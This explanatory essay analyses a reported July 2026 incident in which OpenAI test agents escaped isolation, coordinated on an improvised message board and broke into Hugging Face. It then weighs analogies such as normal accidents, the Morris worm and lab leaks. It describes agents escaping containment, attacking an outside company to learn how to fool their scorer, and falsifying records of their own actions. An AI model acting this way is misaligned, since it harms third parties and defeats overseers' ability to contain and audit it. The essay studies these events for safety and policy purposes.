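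Scales of autonomy also differ. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel adapted theirs from the levels of driving automation, and its top level means nobody oversees the system. The scale used by Mitchell and colleagues measures control over the program, so this coding agent would be at the top and ChatGPT-3.5 at the bottom. A company that reports an agent's "level" therefore needs to say which scale it used.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel point out that a profile also changes whenever someone connects the model to something new. The profile is therefore only as accurate as the assessor's knowledge of those connections. An agent confined to a simulation can score at most 3 for efficacy. An assessor who scored OpenAI's agents as confined in July 2026 would have relied on a test environment that failed to contain them.

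The four properties don't include the number of copies running. A thousand copies of the airline's refund agent have the same profile as one copy, although they can pay out a thousand times as much. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest that later versions could include speed, scale and whether anyone can reverse the effects. The airline's supervisor would probably have found these additions more useful than the agent's generality score.

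## One event under several analogies: the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Within seven weeks, commentators had compared this to a badly configured tool, a nuclear accident, a computer worm, a chemical spill, a laboratory leak, a product recall and an air crash. Others said that the agents had gone rogue. Because everyone was describing the same few days, readers can check what each comparison gets right and what conclusions it leads to.

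### What happened

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test with 898 tasks. In each task, an agent must exploit a weakness in software to retrieve a hidden string of text, called a flag. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the most its models could do, and relied on isolation instead. Each agent was supposed to have no internet access and no contact with the others.

The agents could install software through a shared service inside OpenAI, and that service could reach the internet. Agents learned to leave notes for one another on the service, and later found flaws in it that let them out. The dates come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the company's longer technical report.

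| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves a note on the shared service asking others for a missing file |
| Late May | Agents reach the internet, and an OpenAI team notices some of this activity |
| 27 June | After an alert, staff trace the activity to an ExploitGym run and advise that it need not stop |
| 4–7 July | The agents' heavy use crashes the service. OpenAI rebuilds it, which happens to erase the notes, and resumes testing |
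| 8 July | Agents set up a new message board and get back onto the internet |
| 10 July | An agent finds 14 Hugging Face users' credentials exposed online and shares them |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an attack by an unknown AI system |
| 19–20 July | OpenAI investigates an alert and connects its agents to the attack |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its part |

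METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents on the main message board together sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in the attack, a small minority of the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI had launched.

According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's reconstruction of about 17,600 actions over four and a half days, or nearly three a minute. The only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets that seemed connected with the test. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company found no tampering with its public models. The agents therefore did much less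 damage than their access allowed.

After the attack, agents spent most of another week breaking into OpenAI's own research network. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI learned that it was responsible for the attack on Hugging Face only when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and heard that they had already been revoked.

### What the agents were after

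At first both companies thought the agents had broken in to get the answers to the test, and OpenAI (2026) said so in its first statement. METR concluded instead that the agents had attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, so that they could fool it. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag.

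They were wrong about the scorer. OpenAI's version checked only the flag, so the attack could not have improved their results.

Most of the agents on the board had tasks that seemed impossible. The 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed there. Agents also looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions, and METR found small falsified passages in about 7% of the transcripts it examined.

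One agent wrote that the attack was "arguably unauthorized" and carried on. Another paused over the same problem until a third agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Others refused to take part, including one that called the break-in "clearly unethical".

METR's account is the best independent one, but it has limits. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had to rely on often unreliable AI models to read more than a thousand very long transcripts. OpenAI set the scope, which excluded the events in May and the company's response. METR says OpenAI was very forthcoming. It also admits that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future affected some of its drafting decisions, though it stands by its conclusions.

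Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face*, adds that OpenAI did not give the investigators access to the internal model that drove most of the attack and had not kept about 10% of the logs. He cites Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who said the public would be furious if an aircraft manufacturer limited a crash investigation in this way. The comparison with an air crash suggests giving investigators legal powers to demand evidence. The Decoder reports that METR has itself called for independent investigations into root causes. Such investigators would have a harder job than air crash investigators, because AI agents, unlike flight recorders, can try to edit their own data.

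### A tool badly set up

Before the August reports, the computer scientist Cal Newport argued that nothing very surprising had happened. The harness (the program around the model) had simply carried out the model's plan. He compared the system to an AI coding tool used to attack software instead of writing it. Because such tools often come up with odd plans, he blamed OpenAI's "sloppiness" in letting one run without enough restrictions. He cited a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI had received a warning about a possible "breakaway hacking incident".

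Live Science's *No, OpenAI's models didn't go 'rogue' when they broke into Hugging Face* presents a similar view. It quotes Oli Buckley, a professor of cybersecurity, who imagines telling a dog to fetch a ball while the garden gate is open. If the dog fetches one from the park, its owner has underestimated how literally it would take the task.

Much of this is accurate. OpenAI had asked for hacking, had left a way out, and was not running the monitoring it used on many of its training runs. When it later repeated the tasks with the instructions and software that ChatGPT's customers get, it found that attacks on infrastructure could become more than 100 times rarer.

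But a coding tool does one job for one user, while these agents had separate jobs, divided up the work, gave one another assignments and waited for permission to proceed. Newport described a single model with a strange plan because that was roughly what the public knew in July. The dog in Buckley's analogy also does not know that the park is off limits, but some agents wrote that Hugging Face was off limits.

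The obvious remedy is to set up tests properly. *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* (Klonick, 2026) takes much the same view of OpenAI but goes further. Klonick, a law professor, wants companies to report incidents, let independent auditors examine their tests, and pay for harm to third parties. Unlike Newport's diagnosis, her proposals would still make sense if the agents turned out to be more than tools.

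### Normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow published *Normal Accidents* in 1984, five years after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station. He wanted to explain why serious accidents happen in systems with capable staff and several layers of protection, and he concluded that two properties of these systems matter most.

The first is complexity. The parts of a complex system affect one another in ways that the designers didn't plan and the operators can't easily see, often because one part does several jobs. The second is tight coupling, where each step quickly leads to the next and nobody can pause the process to think.

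Either property is manageable alone. A university is complex, but there is usually time to sort out a muddle over exam dates. A dam is tightly coupled, but engineers can see what is going wrong when it starts to fail. A nuclear power station has both properties, so a few small failures can combine into something that nobody understands until it is too late. Perrow called this a "normal" accident because it results from the design of the system, even if it rarely happens. Extra safety devices may not help much, since they add parts that can interact.

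At Three Mile Island, the pumps that supplied water to the steam generators stopped, and closed valves blocked the backup supply. A relief valve then opened and stuck open. A light in the control room suggested the valve had closed, but it showed only that the system had signaled the valve to close. The operators thought the reactor had too much water, so they cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the core melted.

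*OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, applies Perrow's theory to the Hugging Face attack. The half of the theory about complexity fits very well. The service for installing software also became a message board and a route to the internet, which its designers had not planned. OpenAI fixed one flaw in the service in early July, and agents found another within days.

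The coupling half of the analogy fits badly. A reactor keeps producing heat after its operators shut it down, but OpenAI could have stopped its test at any time and lost only some research time. It also had plenty of warning. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. The staff who responded to the alert on 27 June had already identified the improvised message board, but the leaders who dealt with the crash in July did not know how significant it was. This was an ordinary failure to pass on information, and Perrow thought ordinary failures caused most accidents.

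The Three Mile Island accident had a similar history. In 1977 a relief valve of the same kind stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where the operators stopped the leak in time. Nobody passed the lesson on to the operators at Three Mile Island. The accident may therefore be a better comparison for OpenAI than the theory Perrow drew from it.

Perrow wanted to redesign some dangerous technologies and abandon others, including nuclear power. FAI prefers to accept that accidents will happen, learn from them and build teams that can respond quickly. It says Perrow did not consider that society might choose this approach. That is a little unfair, because he was willing to tolerate several risky technologies, such as chemical plants, after weighing the damage they could do against how hard it would be to do without them. By his standard, FAI's approach is reasonable only if society could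 tolerate the worst accident that agents could plausibly cause.

### The Morris worm

FAI also compares the attack to the Morris worm. In November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program to measure the size of the network by copying itself from computer to computer. A bug made it spread much too aggressively, and within hours it had disabled about 6,000 machines, roughly 10% of the internet. Rob Joyce, a former cybersecurity director at the National Security Agency, called the Hugging Face attack the most consequential hack since then.

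The Morris worm and the Hugging Face intrusion both began as American experiments that got out of control without anyone intending harm. But unlike the worm, which followed instructions Morris had written, the agents followed a plan that nobody had written. Morris also deliberately sent his program to other people's computers, whereas OpenAI had tried, though not very hard, to keep the agents off them.

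Bruce Schneier, a security expert, asks why the government hasn't charged OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, and how its case differs from Morris's. A jury convicted Morris under that law in 1990, and an appeals court ruled that prosecutors had to prove he intended the unauthorized access, but not the damage. Prosecutors probably couldn't show that OpenAI intended its agents to enter Hugging Face's computers, so Schneier's comparison works better as a criticism of the law than as a prediction of how a court would rule.

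FAI looks instead at what happened to the network. In response to the worm, officials announced the Computer Emergency Response Team at Carnegie Mellon University five weeks later. It started with four part-time workers. Similar teams around the world took more than a decade to learn to trust one another. FAI calls for something like this for AI agents, but much sooner.

FAI supports this by saying that the identity of Hugging Face's attacker became known only weeks later, in a conference talk. But OpenAI told Hugging Face on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, and told the public the next day. The August talk added details. A better network of response teams might not have shortened the week's delay much, because OpenAI didn't yet know it had anything to report.

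### Industrial accidents and laboratory leaks

In *Downwind of the Labs* (2026), Rich Mogull, chief analyst at the Cloud Security Alliance, draws on training for chemical emergencies, where responders first work out which way the fumes are drifting. Mogull points out that governments regulate chemical plants because a leak can reach people who never agreed to the risk, not to protect the owners' profits.

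The comparison's main strength is that it accounts for harm to an outsider. When a faulty CrowdStrike update crashed about 8.5 million computers, the affected companies had chosen to install the product. But Hugging Face had no contract covering OpenAI's tests. Mogull thinks these may be the first significant cases in which a computing accident directly hit an organization with no relationship to the company that caused it. The Morris worm also hit thousands of strangers, but it was released by a student, not a company.

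The comparison is weaker for predicting who is at risk. Fumes drift with the wind, so a chemical plant can map the streets that a leak would reach. OpenAI's agents picked Hugging Face because they guessed it might hold something useful. To identify possible targets in advance, OpenAI would have had to predict what its agents might look for and who had it.

Mogull advises treating the agent as hostile when isolating it, monitoring it without relying on its own logs, and having an off switch that doesn't need its cooperation. The falsified transcripts particularly support his advice about logs.

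*OpenAI's Lab Leak*, by the newsletter writer mtslive, compares the attack to a laboratory leak but barely develops the idea beyond the title, though it deserves more attention. A laboratory may keep a dangerous virus to study how dangerous it is, so safety depends on the room and the procedures. OpenAI was in much the same position after it switched off the models' safeguards. Before starting work on an organism, laboratories also decide how much containment it needs, which would be a sensible rule for AI tests.

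However, an escaped virus can keep multiplying after the laboratory destroys its own samples. FAI's *On the Loose* (2026) points out that the agents' model weights never left OpenAI's computers, so someone could have ended the attack by shutting those computers down.

Klonick reports a more drastic biological comparison by Andrea Miotti of ControlAI, a group that campaigns on the risk of extinction from AI. Miotti likened the most advanced models to biological weapons and renewed his call for an international ban on superintelligence. Such a ban would again raise the problems of arms control.

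### A product recall

In *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance*, Buie-Moltz reports that Chris Parker, a professor at the University of Virginia's Darden School of Business, sees parallels with product recalls. A manufacturer may discover a defect that neither its customers nor regulators can see, so the law needs to give it reasons to come forward and penalize it if it doesn't. His colleague Timothy Laseter emphasizes the incentives to disclose, because companies that expect punishment or a shutdown may hide what they find.

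The comparison is right about who has the information. Hugging Face had recorded thousands of the attacker's actions and still did not know which model was behind them, while OpenAI had the means to find out. The comparison fits less well because the model mainly responsible was an internal prototype with no buyers, and OpenAI could simply deactivate it.

GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part, is a closer fit. *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI made it widely available on 9 July, while the test was still running. But it's still hard to say what OpenAI should have recalled. A carmaker can replace a faulty brake, whereas a model's behaviour depends heavily on its instructions and surroundings.

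### An agent gone rogue

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Going rogue*, accepts nearly everything in the Live Science article except its headline. Buckley had said that the models did not develop an agenda of their own. Häggström answers that the same is true of the "paperclip maximizer", an imaginary AI that follows its makers' instruction to produce paperclips so effectively that it causes a catastrophe. If an AI could destroy the world without "going rogue", it is not very reassuring that OpenAI's models had not gone rogue.

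The August reports suggest that Häggström conceded too much. OpenAI says that some agents stopped considering what would help with their own tasks and worked for what they called the "swarm" or "collective". METR found agents that risked failing their tasks so that others could learn about the scorer. OpenAI had not given the agents these aims, which they probably picked up from other agents.

Most of the agents OpenAI launched never joined the message board, some that found it refused to help, and others got in one another's way. The word "rogue" doesn't fit this behavior well because it suggests one determined rebel. The usual remedies for a rogue AI are to train it to have better goals and make sure people can shut it down.

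| Comparison | What fits | What doesn't | Suggested remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air crash | Outsiders need to know the cause | Some of the records are missing or falsified | Investigators with legal powers |
| Badly set-up tool | OpenAI had removed safeguards and left a way out | Agents with separate tasks worked together | Better test settings, or audits and liability |
| Normal accident | One service did jobs nobody had planned | OpenAI had time to stop | Redesign, abandon, or prepare to respond |
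| Morris worm | An experiment got out of control | Morris meant to enter other people's computers | Prosecution, or emergency response teams |
| Industrial accident | The victim had not agreed to the risk | The agents chose their target | Strict containment and outside regulation |
| Laboratory leak | The test was meant to study a danger | The models stayed on OpenAI's computers | Containment that matches the danger |
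| Product recall | OpenAI had information that outsiders lacked | The main model had no buyers | Incentives and duties to disclose |
| Rogue agent | Agents went beyond what anyone had asked | Most never joined in and some refused | Shutdown powers and better training |

### Disagreements over facts and over words

Some of the early arguments were about facts, such as whether the agents were looking for answers or for information about the scorer, and whether they could tell they were doing something wrong. Better evidence has mostly settled these. In July, Fortune (2026) published the claim that the AI "didn't know it was hacking", which is hard to reconcile with an agent that described the attack as unauthorized.

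Häggström reports that a few people suspected a publicity stunt. That is also hard to believe, since Hugging Face had reported an unknown attacker to the police before OpenAI said anything.

People also argued about whether the models were brilliant or the test environment was poor. OpenAI had called the environment "highly isolated", while security experts quoted by Klonick suspected that the company had built it badly. Both sides were partly right, because the agents used previously unknown flaws and did so after OpenAI had ignored warnings for weeks.

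Other disagreements would remain even if everyone had read every log. Kahn describes a quarrel over the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's use of the word "civilizations" for the agents' message boards. Critics said that such humanlike language distracts from OpenAI's responsibility. Kahn agrees that the company must answer for what happened, but thinks an imprecise metaphor can help non-experts see why it matters. He and the critics disagree about how the word will affect readers, which the logs cannot settle.

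The argument over "rogue" is mostly of this kind too. Buckley worries that people will imagine malice and overlook the test's design. Häggström worries that they will blame the design and overlook what a more capable model might do in a better-designed test. A company could take both worries seriously without deciding what "rogue" means.

### Which comparisons could have warned of the attack

Commentators chose these comparisons after the attack, when matches were easy to find. It is harder to find a comparison that would have led an assessor in June 2026 to check something important.

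The industrial and laboratory comparisons do well on this test. Someone who thought of ExploitGym as a chemical plant or a virus laboratory would have asked, before it started, what could get out and who it could reach. Security teams that treat agents as possible insiders would probably have questioned OpenAI's decision to give many agents the same credentials for the shared service.

The paperclip argument was a good guide to the agents' behaviour. People had warned for years that a capable system might pursue an assigned goal by unacceptable means, and researchers had seen harmless examples of this. OpenAI mentions an AI in a boat-racing game that learned to collect the same targets repeatedly instead of finishing the course. But nobody could have used the argument to work out which piece of software to worry about.

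Perrow's theory might have done so, since it implies that engineers should be suspicious of any part that serves many others. It is less useful as a forecast, because it predicts that a complex, tightly coupled system will have an accident eventually, so years without one don't count against the theory. Comparisons with recalls and the Morris worm mainly help in deciding what to do afterwards.

The best warnings came from OpenAI's own observations, not from an analogy. OpenAI had seen agents use the message board in May and had traced suspicious activity to the test in June. Anyone deciding whether to continue would have learned more from those observations than from the history of nuclear power.

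### What "sandbox" and "test" leave out

Programmers call an isolated computing environment a sandbox, after the place where children can play without making a mess elsewhere. "Test" also sounds safe, because someone who does badly in an exam normally hurts nobody else, and the name ExploitGym suggests exercise. The assumption that a test is harmless to outsiders works well enough for a chatbot answering questions, but an agent that can attack computers may be at its most dangerous during a test.

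Besides removing safeguards, OpenAI gave the agents very hard tasks and a score to pursue, and ran them in huge numbers. If 20,000 agents each have an independent one in 10,000 chance of finding a way out, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 86%. One success is enough when the agents share a message board, because the agent that finds the way out can tell the others.

Chernobyl, a worse nuclear accident than Three Mile Island, is also a precedent here. The reactor exploded in 1986 during a safety test, for which the operators had disabled some of its protections.

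Other AI companies' models were involved in similar incidents in 2026. According to the newsletter writer Elmira, Anthropic disclosed in late July that its agents had gained unauthorized access to three companies in three incidents, the earliest in April. Kahn reports that one of the most serious happened while outside evaluators were testing Anthropic's Mythos model. Mogull describes a Meta model that reached another company's systems because an outside testing firm had made a configuration error.

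These cases make it hard to blame everything on carelessness at OpenAI. They also show that hiring outside testers, which many people recommend for good reasons, creates another place where containment can fail.

Giving up such tests would be worse, since companies would then release models without knowing what they could do. Complete isolation would be safer, but OpenAI had connected the agents to the shared service because many tasks require installing software, and an agent that cannot install it might fail for reasons unrelated to its ability. A company could instead put copies of the necessary software on a machine with no outside connection, though this would be slower and less convenient, as precautions in a chemical plant often are.

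The assumption that tests are harmless also appears in regulation. Peter Wallich, who used to work at the UK's AI Security Institute, told Kahn and Forlini that most existing rules don't cover what companies do with models internally. The attack began during this internal use, which people tend to ignore if they expect AI to do harm only as its use spreads.

### The response so far

Kahn and Forlini report that some AI security experts had long said governments would act only after a "Three Mile Island for AI". The original accident killed nobody, but more than 100,000 people left their homes. The government tightened its oversight, and the nuclear industry set up its own inspection body within the year. American utilities also largely stopped ordering new reactors, an effect that some people hoping for an AI equivalent don't consider.

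OpenAI calls the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot". The attack was much less visible than a damaged nuclear reactor, and nobody had to evacuate. Even so, members of Congress introduced two bills within two days of OpenAI's disclosure.

The AI Kill Switch Act, from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would require large AI companies to report safety incidents and be able to slow or shut down their systems, with penalties of up to $20 million a day. When Lieu introduced the bill, he said, "Powerful AI systems can go rogue." The FRONTIER Act, from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would require risk management, independent audits and incident reports, and so treats AI companies more like operators of hazardous plants.

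Klonick thinks that talk of rogue AI leads to the wrong rules, because a kill switch guards against an overly powerful machine when the problem was a careless company. The events of July partly support her. OpenAI was already able to stop its agents, but its staff decided not to on 27 June, and during the attack nobody there knew that the agents needed to be stopped.

Yet switching agents off does seem to have worked. Many of the agents involved stopped running early on 12 July, and the attack then wound down. METR could not determine why they stopped, but Kahn says the investigators thought OpenAI had probably ended those tests without realizing what the agents were doing. A kill switch would therefore be useful, but only to a company watching closely enough to know when to use it. The bill's requirement to report incidents might do as much good.

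By contrast, Kahn reported on 1 September that the American government wanted other G20 countries to support principles that would discourage the creation of new AI regulators.

By then, company practices had changed more than the law. OpenAI had paused some of its training, tightened isolation and required monitoring of its most capable models when they use tools. Staff are supposed to pause the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that one of the most severe alerts is false. Anthropic had paused high-risk evaluations and some training, and imposed stricter requirements on outside testers. It also called for a lawful way for companies to coordinate a slowdown. Most of these precautions resemble those at a chemical plant, although the speeches in Congress were about rogue AI.

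The monitoring is the most doubtful part. It uses AI models to read other models' reasoning, and OpenAI says its current system would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. But OpenAI had improved its monitors with this attack in mind, which gave them an advantage they won't have against a new attack. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, found that the AI models he used to analyse the logs were often wrong or missed important details. Kahn reports that many security experts recommend the same limits on access that companies use against insiders.
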